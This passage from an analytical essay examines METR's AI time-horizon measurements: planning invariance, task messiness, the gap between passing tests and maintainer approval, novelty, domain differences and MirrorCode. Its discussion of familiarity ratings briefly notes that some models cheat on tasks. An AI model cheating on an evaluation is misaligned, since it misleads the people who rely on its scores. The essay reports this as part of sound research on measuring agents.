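3. The agent takes the same action towards the goal as towards the waypoint. The waypoint is nearby, so that action is optimal and keeps the agent on the shortest route.
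4. The agent therefore acts optimally on all trips shorter than 2c. The same reasoning extends this to 4c, 8c and beyond.

An agent can get planning invariance from the way it estimates distances. Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric, which is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Here s is the starting point, g the goal and w any waypoint. The inequality means that going through a waypoint never shortens the distance to the goal. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can vary with direction, as when a steep path takes longer to climb than to descend. Myers and colleagues prove that an agent that always minimises such a distance can be planning invariant, and that without planning invariance, success on short trips does not guarantee success on long ones.

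The theory assumes that the agent has mastered short trips everywhere, including around the distant goal, and it does not cover places that training left out entirely. Planning invariance is not enough without this mastery. An agent that moves at random is perfectly planning invariant, because it ignores its goal and waypoints make no difference to it, but it is bad at trips of every length. The theory therefore applies to unfamiliarly long sequences of familiar steps, and not to long projects that involve new tools or situations.

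Real agents also make errors each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues write η (eta) for the fraction of an agent's success rate that survives a doubling. They define its reach as the sum of its success rates over all distances, in units of the distance at which it always succeeds. If η is the same at every doubling and less than one half, then:

reach = 1 + η / (1 − 2η)

An η of 0 gives a reach of 1, and an η of 0.1 gives 1.125. If η is 0.5 or more, the reach is infinite, because each new range contains twice as many distances as the last, which at least offsets the drop in the agent's success rate. On a simple navigation task, a method built to respect the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8, while some methods without that feature were close to 0.5.

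Harder tasks showed that η need not stay the same. Myers and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals within 10 metres, then tested them much further away. One was a four-legged "ant" in a winding maze and the other a humanoid. The table shows how much of their success rate remained when the distance doubled:

| Robot and method | From 5 to 10 m | From 15 to 30 m | From 25 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
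| Ant, triangle inequality built in | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Ant, standard network | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Humanoid, triangle inequality built in | 100% | 69% | 24% |
| Humanoid, standard network | 100% | 60% | 16% |

If failures only compounded, with a constant risk per metre, the better ant, which kept 93% of its success over an extra 15 metres, would have kept about 89% over an extra 25, but it kept 25%. The same calculation predicts 54% for the better humanoid, which kept 24%. The risk per metre seems to have risen beyond the trained range, as we would expect if robots fail more often the further they are from their training. But the longest trips through the maze may also have involved more bends, and a time limit on each attempt could have cut off robots that were slow but competent.

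The same method did better in both environments at equal multiples of the training distance. How far an agent must generalise to handle a longer task therefore depends partly on the agent's design, which neither human time nor the length ratio measures. Myers and colleagues leave tests on language-based agents to future work.

### Puzzle steps and human hours

None of these experiments measures length in human time, and step counts convert poorly into it. If a person took ten seconds to look up and add each number, the 2,176 steps that GPT-5 completed with a success rate of at least 80% would amount to about six hours of work. METR's original 80% horizon for the same model was 25 minutes, though METR would not count the sum as a six-hour task, since it splits into independent parts. Rein estimates that METR's longer tasks take an agent 10 to 50 actions, so a day of software work can take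 fewer actions than a hard Sudoku, though each software action may require much more reasoning.

Steps also vary in importance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the conversation, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. The same study distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn a 20-step task into an 80-step run. A long run may therefore go badly because the agent was already failing, not because of its length. Measuring task length by how long a human takes avoids this confusion, as do experiments that fix the number of required steps in advance.

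A long task also doesn't always require a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in and the ability to keep information between sessions as three independent properties. In the adding task, steps and text increase together unless the experimenter deletes old turns, but an agent on a long software project could work from short notes.

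The puzzles are therefore better evidence of why accuracy falls on longer tasks than of how much it falls. An agent working on a company's accounts can compound small errors or repeat its own mistakes, just as a model does when adding numbers. But we can't infer the drop in accuracy between four and eight hours of work from the drop between the fourth and eighth steps of a workflow.

More realistic tasks could narrow the gap. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* proposes a benchmark that lengthens tasks in web navigation, operating systems, databases and simulated physical environments. Every added step must be necessary even for an ideal agent, and a program should be able to check the solution. Timing people on these tasks would show whether ten database changes that take a person an hour are as hard for an agent as ten that take a day.

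## Messy tasks

Real work tends to get less orderly as it gets longer, whereas an experimenter can lengthen a puzzle and keep everything else the same. During a three-week move of payment records, for example, customers keep paying, colleagues change their minds, and nobody has written down exactly what counts as finished. METR calls this messiness, and its researchers have tried to measure how much it reduces agents' performance beyond what a task's length predicts.

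### The sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues chose 16 features that they expected to be typical of hard real-world tasks and to affect how well agents do. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has, from 0 to 16.

The table sorts the factors into four groups, which are not METR's own:

| Source of difficulty | Factors |
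|---|---|
| Mistakes are costly | A vital resource can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
| The surroundings change | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; the agent has to coordinate several things in real time; an opponent exploits weak play |
| The goal is unclear | Some scoring criteria are unstated; the result has to be useful as well as meet the stated conditions; a program alone can't score it; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
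| The work is realistic or unusual | The task comes from real work; the agent has to seek out information; the situation is novel; the agent has to modify itself or build its own tools; the agent has to make itself better at many kinds of task |

These labels have fairly strict definitions. For permanent mistakes, the raters imagined someone less able than about 80% of people with the right background. They marked the factor as present if this person had more than a 20% chance of making a serious, irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.

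Kwa and colleagues illustrate causes that are hard to tell apart with the example of an agent speeding up a computer network. The network occasionally slows down or fails, and the agent can't easily tell whether its own changes, the amount of traffic or chance is responsible. They also describe a small language model that is accurate enough to meet the stated conditions but isn't useful because it takes a minute to produce each token.

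Unstated criteria make a task messy only if they leave the agent unsure what to do. The question of how many days March 2022 had is clear without scoring criteria, but an engineer asked to make a program both faster and smaller needs to know which matters more.

By these definitions, moving the payment records would have about ten of the factors, including live data, errors that can't be undone, unwritten criteria and no tests to run.

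### Scores and success rates

METR's own tasks are much tidier than writing a good research paper, which Kwa and colleagues estimate would score between 9 and 15 for messiness. METR's tasks average 3.2, and none scores above 8. They are tidier partly because METR needs a program to grade every task. They also involve no cooperation with other agents, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few of them, partly because successful human attempts at such tasks are more expensive to collect.

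Longer tasks in the set tend to be messier, and very few short ones have high messiness scores. To allow for this, Kwa and colleagues compared each HCAST task's messiness with its excess success rate. This time they measured the excess as the observed rate minus the predicted rate, without dividing by the predicted rate.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. The R² was 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length. If an agent completes 60% of tasks with a messiness score of 2, we would expect it to complete about 36% of equally long tasks with a score of 5.

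The straight line is a rough approximation and can't hold for much messier work. A research paper with a messiness score of 15 would be almost 12 points messier than METR's average task, which would lower the predicted success rate by about 96 percentage points. For most agents and task lengths, the predicted rate would then be below zero.

The transcripts show part of the reason for the lower success rates. In two tasks, the agents guessed at information they lacked, whereas a person who knew it was missing would usually look for it first. In one, METR told the agents that a local file explained how to use a piece of software, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. In the other, they had to read a file in an unknown text encoding, and even the best models tried one encoding after another without ever running the standard command that identifies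 it.

Agents have nevertheless improved about as quickly on messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. However, no task in the set scores above 8 for messiness, so even the messier half is tidy compared with much office work, and progress could be slower on tasks like the payment move.

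Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same scores. He argues that METR's headline result should have been that no model in its graph completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, since messier tasks are more like real work. But the messier half also contains more of the long tasks, which agents fail more often anyway. On messier tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 points, so it had reached at least 40% by May 2025. Newer models may explain part of the difference between the two figures, but the 30% figure can't be due to messiness alone.

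The choice of factors is a more serious problem for the 8.1-point estimate. Kwa and colleagues say they chose factors partly because they thought current models struggled with them. The score leaves out features of real work that may help agents, such as a large archive of past solutions to search. The estimate could therefore exaggerate how much messiness in general harms agents. Kwa and colleagues also expect messiness scores to predict success less well for models released long before or after their analysis.

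### Separating messiness from length

If longer tasks are also messier, a comparison of short and long tasks mixes the two effects. In an invented example, suppose that making a task ten times as long costs an agent 10 percentage points of success. Suppose also that tasks ten times as long score 2 points higher on messiness, and that each of those points costs 8.1 percentage points. A regression of success on length alone, which fits a straight line through the results, would report that a tenfold increase in length costs:

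10 + 2 × 8.1 = 26.2 percentage points

Messiness accounts for more than three-fifths of this apparent effect of length. Someone who used the 26.2 points to predict success on a long but tidy task would badly underestimate the agent.

Kwa and colleagues allowed for length before they looked at messiness, which creates the opposite problem. Their method attributes to length everything that length and messiness have in common, so it leaves too little for messiness to explain. To see how much, suppose the success rate S depends on both:

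S = a − bL − cM + noise

Here L is the logarithm of the task's length, M is its messiness, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. The number c is the true cost of one point of messiness. A line fitted to length alone also absorbs the part of messiness that length predicts, which we can write as M̂. The leftover error is then:

leftover = −c(M − M̂) + noise

The leftover still contains the true cost c, but it applies only to unexpected messiness, the part that length doesn't predict. The second regression compares the leftover with the whole of M, which varies more. It therefore finds a smaller slope:

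estimated cost = c × variance of (M − M̂) / variance of M = c × (1 − ρ²)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between messiness and log length. Log length accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in messiness and leaves 1 − ρ² unexplained.

| Correlation ρ | Estimated cost if the true cost is 8.1 points | True cost if the estimated cost is 8.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
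| 0.7 | 4.1 | 15.9 |

Kwa and colleagues plot messiness against length but do not give the correlation, so we can't tell which row applies to METR's tasks. The formula is exact only if both steps fit straight lines to the same tasks, but METR's predictions came from the logistic curves, which it had also fitted to the single-step tasks, so the size of the error could differ. A single regression on both length and messiness would avoid the problem. A later analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, also compares features of METR's tasks with the error that remains after accounting for length, so it may underestimate some of those features' effects.

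The method may therefore bias the 8.1-point figure downward and METR's choice of factors may bias it upward, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

The estimate allows for task length, which already includes any extra time that messiness adds for people, such as an hour spent hunting for missing information. The 8.1 points are therefore how much messiness lowers agents' success beyond what that extra time would predict. A feature that slowed people a lot and agents only a little would raise excess success, even if it made the task harder for both.

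### The scrambled files

Kwa and colleagues found a feature that slowed people but seemed to help the agent. They took an HCAST task that requires searching nested folders for a fact in a research report. One question was how many tasks the best-performing agent had completed, "according to the AR report". To make the task messier, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" or "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the question and told the agent only that the answer was in one of the files.

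| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled | 53 minutes | 50% |

People took more than twice as long, as we would expect when the file names no longer help. OpenAI's o1 did better because the original question used a misleading name, "AR report", for a report called the "ARA report". When o1 searched for the exact words "AR report", it often found nothing and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly and found the report more often.

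With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a typical slope, METR's formula predicts that success would fall from about 60% on the 24-minute tidy version to about 43% on the 53-minute scrambled one. The model scored about 26 points below the prediction on the tidy version and 7 points above it on the scrambled one.

The result shows that changing a task can make it take longer for humans but easier for an agent. It doesn't show that messiness usually helps agents, or even that scrambling the file names helped o1. The experiment also changed the question, which had contained the misleading clue that explained o1's failure. If METR had scrambled the names but kept the clue, o1 might have done no better.

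The comparison also used only about a hundred runs. If METR split them evenly, chance alone would produce a gap of 16 points or more about one time in ten. METR's score might not reflect the difference in messiness, because it marks each factor as either present or absent and both versions require the agent to seek out information.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Two later METR studies isolate one kind of messiness, the difference between passing a program's tests and satisfying a person. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before merging it into the main code. The researchers could score the same pull request by the tests and by a maintainer's review, which changed the standard while keeping the work and its length the same.

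METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts. This is close to the 43% that METR's original horizons for the model would predict for tasks of that length.

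METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the maintainers' tasks took from scratch.

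The time horizon thus predicted how often the agent would write working code, but not that people would still have to finish the job. METR thinks this may partly explain a puzzling result from a randomised trial in early 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Many of the trial's tasks took about an hour, which was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. METR (2026) says AI tools probably speed developers up more now than they did in early 2025, although its newer experiment gave unreliable data because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

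Fifteen pull requests are a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with real maintainers as reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, where a problem counts as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

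Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, compared with about 35 points before it.

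The maintainers rejected some pull requests for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, even though it had passed the tests. METR had told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so the gap would probably have been wider under the projects' normal rules.

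These tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. A large gap between test results and reviewers' judgments can therefore appear on short tasks, where length can explain little of it.

The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the margin of error is wide. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and commenters on the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* object that the study misses a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

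METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from a reviewer and revise the code. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

### Messiness and the agent's training

A task's messiness score, like human time, depends only on the task, so it doesn't measure how far the task is from an agent's training. For an agent trained on thousands of live payment moves, another one would be familiar but would still have about ten of METR's messiness factors.

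Some of the factors also make a task hard however much an agent has practised it. In chess, an opponent exploits weak moves and a single blunder can lose the game, and both of these features are on METR's list of messiness factors. A chess program trained on millions of games still loses to a stronger opponent. Similarly, an agent may learn through practice to back up a live database, but its mistakes there can still do damage.

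Other factors, such as unstated criteria, probably do correlate with distance from the training tasks, because reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can grade. METR suggests this as a reason to expect agents to do better on automatically scored tasks than on other work. Its own measurements may therefore overstate real-world performance. According to the January note, METR could avoid this only by making its gradable tasks more realistic than the developers' training environments, which is hard.

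The faults in the first set of pull requests fit this explanation. Writing documentation and following a project's format are basic skills, and any leading model has been trained on many examples of both. An agent that learned to stop once the code works would skip them even though it could do them. But the same faults could occur if the instructions did not stress documentation and formatting enough, so they don't establish that training was the cause.

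In METR's study with maintainers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally good at making the code work, passing the automatic tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 problems respectively. But GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Both models attempted the same problems, so task length and messiness can't explain the difference. It must come from the models or from how they responded to the setup, and a likely cause is differences in what their developers rewarded.

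If so, developers can reduce this part of the messiness penalty through training. They might use another language model to judge qualities that tests can't check, such as whether documentation is clear. METR thinks the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a lasting barrier if such judges provide useful rewards. This training would help much less once an agent has made an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records.

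## Novel tasks and unfamiliar domains

A tidy task with automatic tests can still be new to an agent if it needs methods, knowledge or combinations of them that were rare or absent in training. Several features tend to come with task length, and novelty is the one closest to distance from training. If novelty affects performance, agents should do better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones of the same length.

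A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* repeated METR's comparison of task length and average success without the single-step tasks. Success still fell by between 7 and 8 percentage points with each doubling of length, but R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. Part of that drop comes from the narrower range of lengths. But length still doesn't explain about half of the variation in success between the longer tasks. Novelty could explain some of it, as could messiness, errors in the human times or chance.

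### Rating METR's tasks for familiarity

In 2026 a researcher looked for the source directly, using task data and software that METR supplied. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the same tools an agent would have, but its job was to rate the task on about 25 factors. Most of these were yes-or-no questions, and several concerned novelty:

- whether the task is close to the training distribution, meaning that it probably belongs to the same broad class as tasks on which a leading model trained, such as standard coding, debugging or data analysis
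- whether an agent can solve it with known approaches only, including roughly known steps for carrying them out
- whether it needs ideas that are neither on the internet nor in the materials provided

The researcher then calculated how far each of four models' success on each task (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) was from that model's fitted time-horizon curve. If familiarity helps, the models should on average score above their curves on the familiar tasks.

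The researcher had picked three factors in advance as the most promising, including one that combined known approaches with the chance to improve a solution step by step. All three had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In the wider set, "known approaches only" was the only factor with a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three metrics. The researcher calls the study mostly a null result.

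Even that one finding needs caution, because a study that tests many factors will turn up some by luck. With 25 independent factors and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. The researcher corrected for this with a stricter threshold, which makes real effects harder to detect as well. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 rated 144 of 160 tasks as close to training and 16 as far from it, and that success on a single task typically strays 30 percentage points from the curve. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

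0.3 × √(1/16 + 1/144) ≈ 0.08

With a correction for 25 tests, the advantage for familiar tasks would have to be about 23 points to count as significant. The study would probably miss a true advantage of ten points, even though a difference of that size would matter a great deal in practice.

The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others, and suggests several reasons why the ratings didn't capture this. METR's tasks are all automatically graded and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they may not differ enough in familiarity. Yes-or-no ratings are crude, and GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions, which might have shown how much new thinking a task needs. Errors in the human times add noise to every departure from the curve. Cheating also adds noise, because a model that cheats on a task it could have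 solved scores zero. Alternatively, several factors may matter at once and overlap in complicated ways.

Another weakness of the rating of closeness to training is that GPT-5.4 could only guess what Anthropic's models had trained on. It also gave each task a single rating for models from two developers, though a task could be familiar to only one developer's models.

Measuring success against the curve also removes any effect that novelty shares with length, as it did for messiness. A null result of this kind could therefore mean either that novelty doesn't matter or that it rises with length.

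After reading many transcripts, the researcher's best guess was that closeness to training explains much of the unevenness within METR's tasks. Knowing roughly which approach to take should help a model a lot, and knowing the details of how to carry it out should help even more. The researcher also thinks it matters whether a model can raise its score in small steps. The study's statistics do not support these views.

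### Horizons in different domains

The differences are larger when the comparison goes beyond software. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and whatever information it could find on how long the tasks take people.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, software and competitive programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
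| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | Doubles about every 20 months |

At the average slope for METR's main tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. A fiftyfold gap in time horizon between software and computer-use tasks is 5.6 doublings, so an agent that completes half of the software tasks of a given length would complete only about 3% of computer-use tasks of that length.

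In its January 2026 note, METR again puts horizons for maths close to those for software, and horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes on a physical task, making coffee.

The gaps may not be due only to distance from training, even though language models learn mostly from text and practise heavily on code. The January note attributes the short horizons in computer use partly to poor perception. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its creators examined. A model might click badly because it has had little practice, or because its network handles images poorly however much it practises. METR doubts that mouse clicks are the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on WebArena, the other benchmark, which lets agents read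 the structure of a web page as text.

The growth rates fit the idea of late practice a little better. Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar pace. At one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold gap amounts to just under two years of progress. We would expect this pattern if developers started training agents on computer use later, but also if general progress lifted both domains equally.

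Human practice affects these figures too. An office worker who has used a mouse for 20 years finds and clicks a button in a second, and anyone who makes coffee every morning does it without thinking. The short human times in these domains make the agents' horizons short. If the people METR compared them with had never used a computer or made coffee, they would have taken longer to do the tasks, and the same agents would have had longer horizons.

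METR found that video length was a poor predictor of whether models could answer questions about a video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the question, and found no clear link between that amount and success. The length of a video differs from the time a person needs to answer, because a viewer can skip ahead, and a question about an hour-long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

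The estimates are rough because some benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and METR had to assume the slope of the curve where it had only an overall score for each model. Researchers had also already turned nearly all the domains into cheap, gradable tests, which makes these domains easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent's horizon for software is weak evidence of its horizon in an unfamiliar occupation.

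### Rebuilding whole programs

Agents can also do far better than their usual horizon suggests. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. METR (2026) published preliminary results in April.

The agent can run the original program with any input, read the documentation and try some example tests. From these it has to work out its own structure for the whole program. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by storing the right answers. It also blocks internet access and scores the agent's code in a separate environment, where the original program isn't available to copy.

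One of the 25 target programs is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees in biology. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a software engineer without AI would take between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251 and failed one of 2,001 tests, which involved a rarely used command.

At 40 hours a week, the human estimate comes to 80 to 680 hours. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which had also rebuilt gotree, had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's main tasks. With a typical slope, that horizon predicts a success rate of about 16% at 80 hours and 3% at 680 hours. One success at such odds could be luck, and nobody has timed a person rebuilding gotree, so the human estimate could be too high. But METR also thinks agents do better on MirrorCode than on its main tasks. It has suggested two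 possible reasons: MirrorCode tasks come with a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks.

If the second reason is right, a job of several weeks can be closer to an agent's training than one of several hours. A developer could easily produce such training tasks, because any public command-line program can serve as a target and running the original gives the right answer to every test.

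Models may also have seen the target programs before, because the programs are open-source and their code was probably in the pretraining data. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found no sign of it for several programs that agents rebuilt, but did find signs for others that agents failed to rebuild. It concludes that memorisation was not the main cause of success, though it can't rule out that memorisation helped. It expects the skill to carry over to programs that the models have never seen.

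That evidence concerns particular programs, however, not the type of task. An agent with no memory of gotree could still have rebuilt hundreds of other programs in training. Agents in the benchmark attempt each program in two languages, generally Go and Ada, and there is far less public code in Ada. The program and the tests are the same both times, so a large gap in success would suggest that familiarity matters, unless people also need much longer in Ada.

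Longer and larger tasks are still harder within MirrorCode. The Decoder reported that the models tested by then handled small programs reliably, but none had solved any of the large ones. Even if developers do train on such tasks, the training had not made the longest ones easy. A METR researcher has said that MirrorCode was less representative than METR's existing tasks, and that agents had solved part of it before it was finished. Its results therefore can't simply be used to extend METR's time-horizon chart upwards.

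### Training on the tasks that METR measures

METR's main tasks could become familiar to agents in the same way. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the developers of HCAST published a short description of every task, in order of length. The tasks that take people about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly machine-learning jobs and "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. An AI company that wanted a longer horizon could write or buy many similar tasks and train its next model on them.

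The essay objects that METR measures exactly the skills companies are concentrating on, though it doesn't accuse anyone of creating this overlap on purpose. Companies have their own reasons to want agents that are good at security and machine learning, and OpenAI has openly trained its Codex models for both.

A small gain on the right tasks can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. Another commenter on the essay notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% across METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. Five per cent of the 170 tasks in the original study is eight or nine tasks. That number is approximate because METR gives some tasks more weight than others, but a developer could plausibly achieve such a gain by training on one or two kinds of task.

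This kind of training reduces how far the agent must generalise without changing how long the task takes a human, as in the case of the ten-hour task whose solution someone posted online. The agent's success rate rises, which under METR's formula can only result in a longer horizon, even if the agent is no better at an equally long task of another kind, such as reconciling a company's accounts.

Some evidence fits this account. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models outperformed older ones especially at training machine-learning models, analysing compiled programs and competing in capture-the-flag contests. These tasks overlap with the skills that the essay names, though older models also had the most room to improve on hard technical tasks.

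Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours, but there were only six, most of them security contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If so, METR's chart shows a gap in the model's subject knowledge as a limit on task length. However, the essay has no direct evidence of what Anthropic left out, and an unlucky selection of tasks could explain the failures on its own.

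Defenders of the time horizon reply that the trend doesn't depend on these few tasks. It goes back to 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and horizons grew steadily for years without anyone training models on hours-long security contests. METR found similar growth in science questions and mathematics, and progress wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any domain. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the recent acceleration could come from the companies' focus on coding, and checks this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress on the index also became about twice as fast in early 2024.

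This is a good reply to the view that the growth is an accident of METR's choice of tasks, but a weaker reply to the worry about distance. Programs can check the answers to science questions, maths problems and programming contests, so developers can train on them too, and progress on several such benchmarks may only mean that the training covered several domains. The essay's author accepts that the trend would probably be exponential with other curves as well, and considers the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities a more serious problem.

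Kwa and colleagues think the faster growth since 2024 could come from reinforcement learning that rewards models for completing tasks as agents. The faster growth might continue, or it might be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. In either case, the trend measures how quickly horizons grow on the kinds of task that companies value and can grade. To find out how much of the growth would carry over to a domain the agent wasn't trained on, someone would have to train two otherwise identical agents, one with security contests and one without, and compare them on the contests and on everything else.

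### What is new to the human

A task can also be new to the person whose time METR measures. METR saw the effect on the small set of changes to its own code for which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Four of the changes have times for both groups. The maintainers also scored the work of OpenAI's o1 by hand, from 0 for a solution that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could merge as it was:

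| Change to METR's code | Maintainer | Contractor | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| One part of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues report that the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a typical slope, the formula predicts an average success rate on these four changes of about 80% using the maintainers' times and about 33% using the contractors' times. o1's actual average score was 0.43.

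The match is weaker than it looks because, with the contractors' times, the formula predicts a success rate of between 28% and 38% for each change, but o1 nearly always succeeded at two and never at the other two. The scores also give partial credit, and the contractor's solution to the statistical problem earned only 0.25, so 113 minutes wasn't enough for a good solution. Four changes can support METR's preference for contractors' times but can't show that those times predict results on single tasks.

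The contractors were slow largely because they often didn't know the tools and methods in METR's code. They had to find out what DVC was (a program for tracking data) or remind themselves how bootstrapping works (a statistical method that resamples the data). The models knew the tools and methods but struggled with the wider context of a real project, such as how one part of the code depends on another.

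We can therefore think of a task's measured length as a sum:

task length = time for someone who knows the project + time spent learning

This is a simplification, since the maintainers may also have been faster programmers. For the "file not found" error, it splits the time into 5 minutes of work and 76 minutes of learning, so learning makes up 94% of the task's length. Human time therefore does reflect unfamiliarity, but it reflects what was unfamiliar to the contractor rather than to the model. If the contractor spent those 76 minutes learning a tool that the model knows from thousands of public examples, the task is much closer to the model's training than its length suggests.

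The reverse happens when a specialist already knows a rare technique. If she takes 80 minutes to apply it, she spends almost none of that time learning. Her task is about as long as the "file not found" task, but it is much further from what an agent was trained on if the agent has never encountered the technique.

METR tries to limit how much people must learn during a task by choosing tasks that need little prior context and matching people to tasks in their field, but some learning remains. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people also spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

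Time spent getting to know unfamiliar code lengthens short tasks the most, relative to their length. SWE-bench Verified gives estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has already had a few hours to get to know the code. When METR had contractors try four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, while METR had counted such problems as about 4 minutes long. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took contractors a little over two hours each, close to the two hours METR had assumed. A fixed addition of around half an hour would produce roughly this pattern, because it makes a four-minute task about eight times as long but a two-hour task only a quarter longer.

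A model's horizon can depend on whose time is counted. Claude 3 Opus, a fairly weak model by the standards of the study, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, where the times assume some familiarity with the code. o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes. Familiarity is only part of the reason, because the two sets contain different problems. But Kwa and colleagues think that the low time estimates for easy problems make weaker models' horizons too short. This would also make progress look faster, and horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

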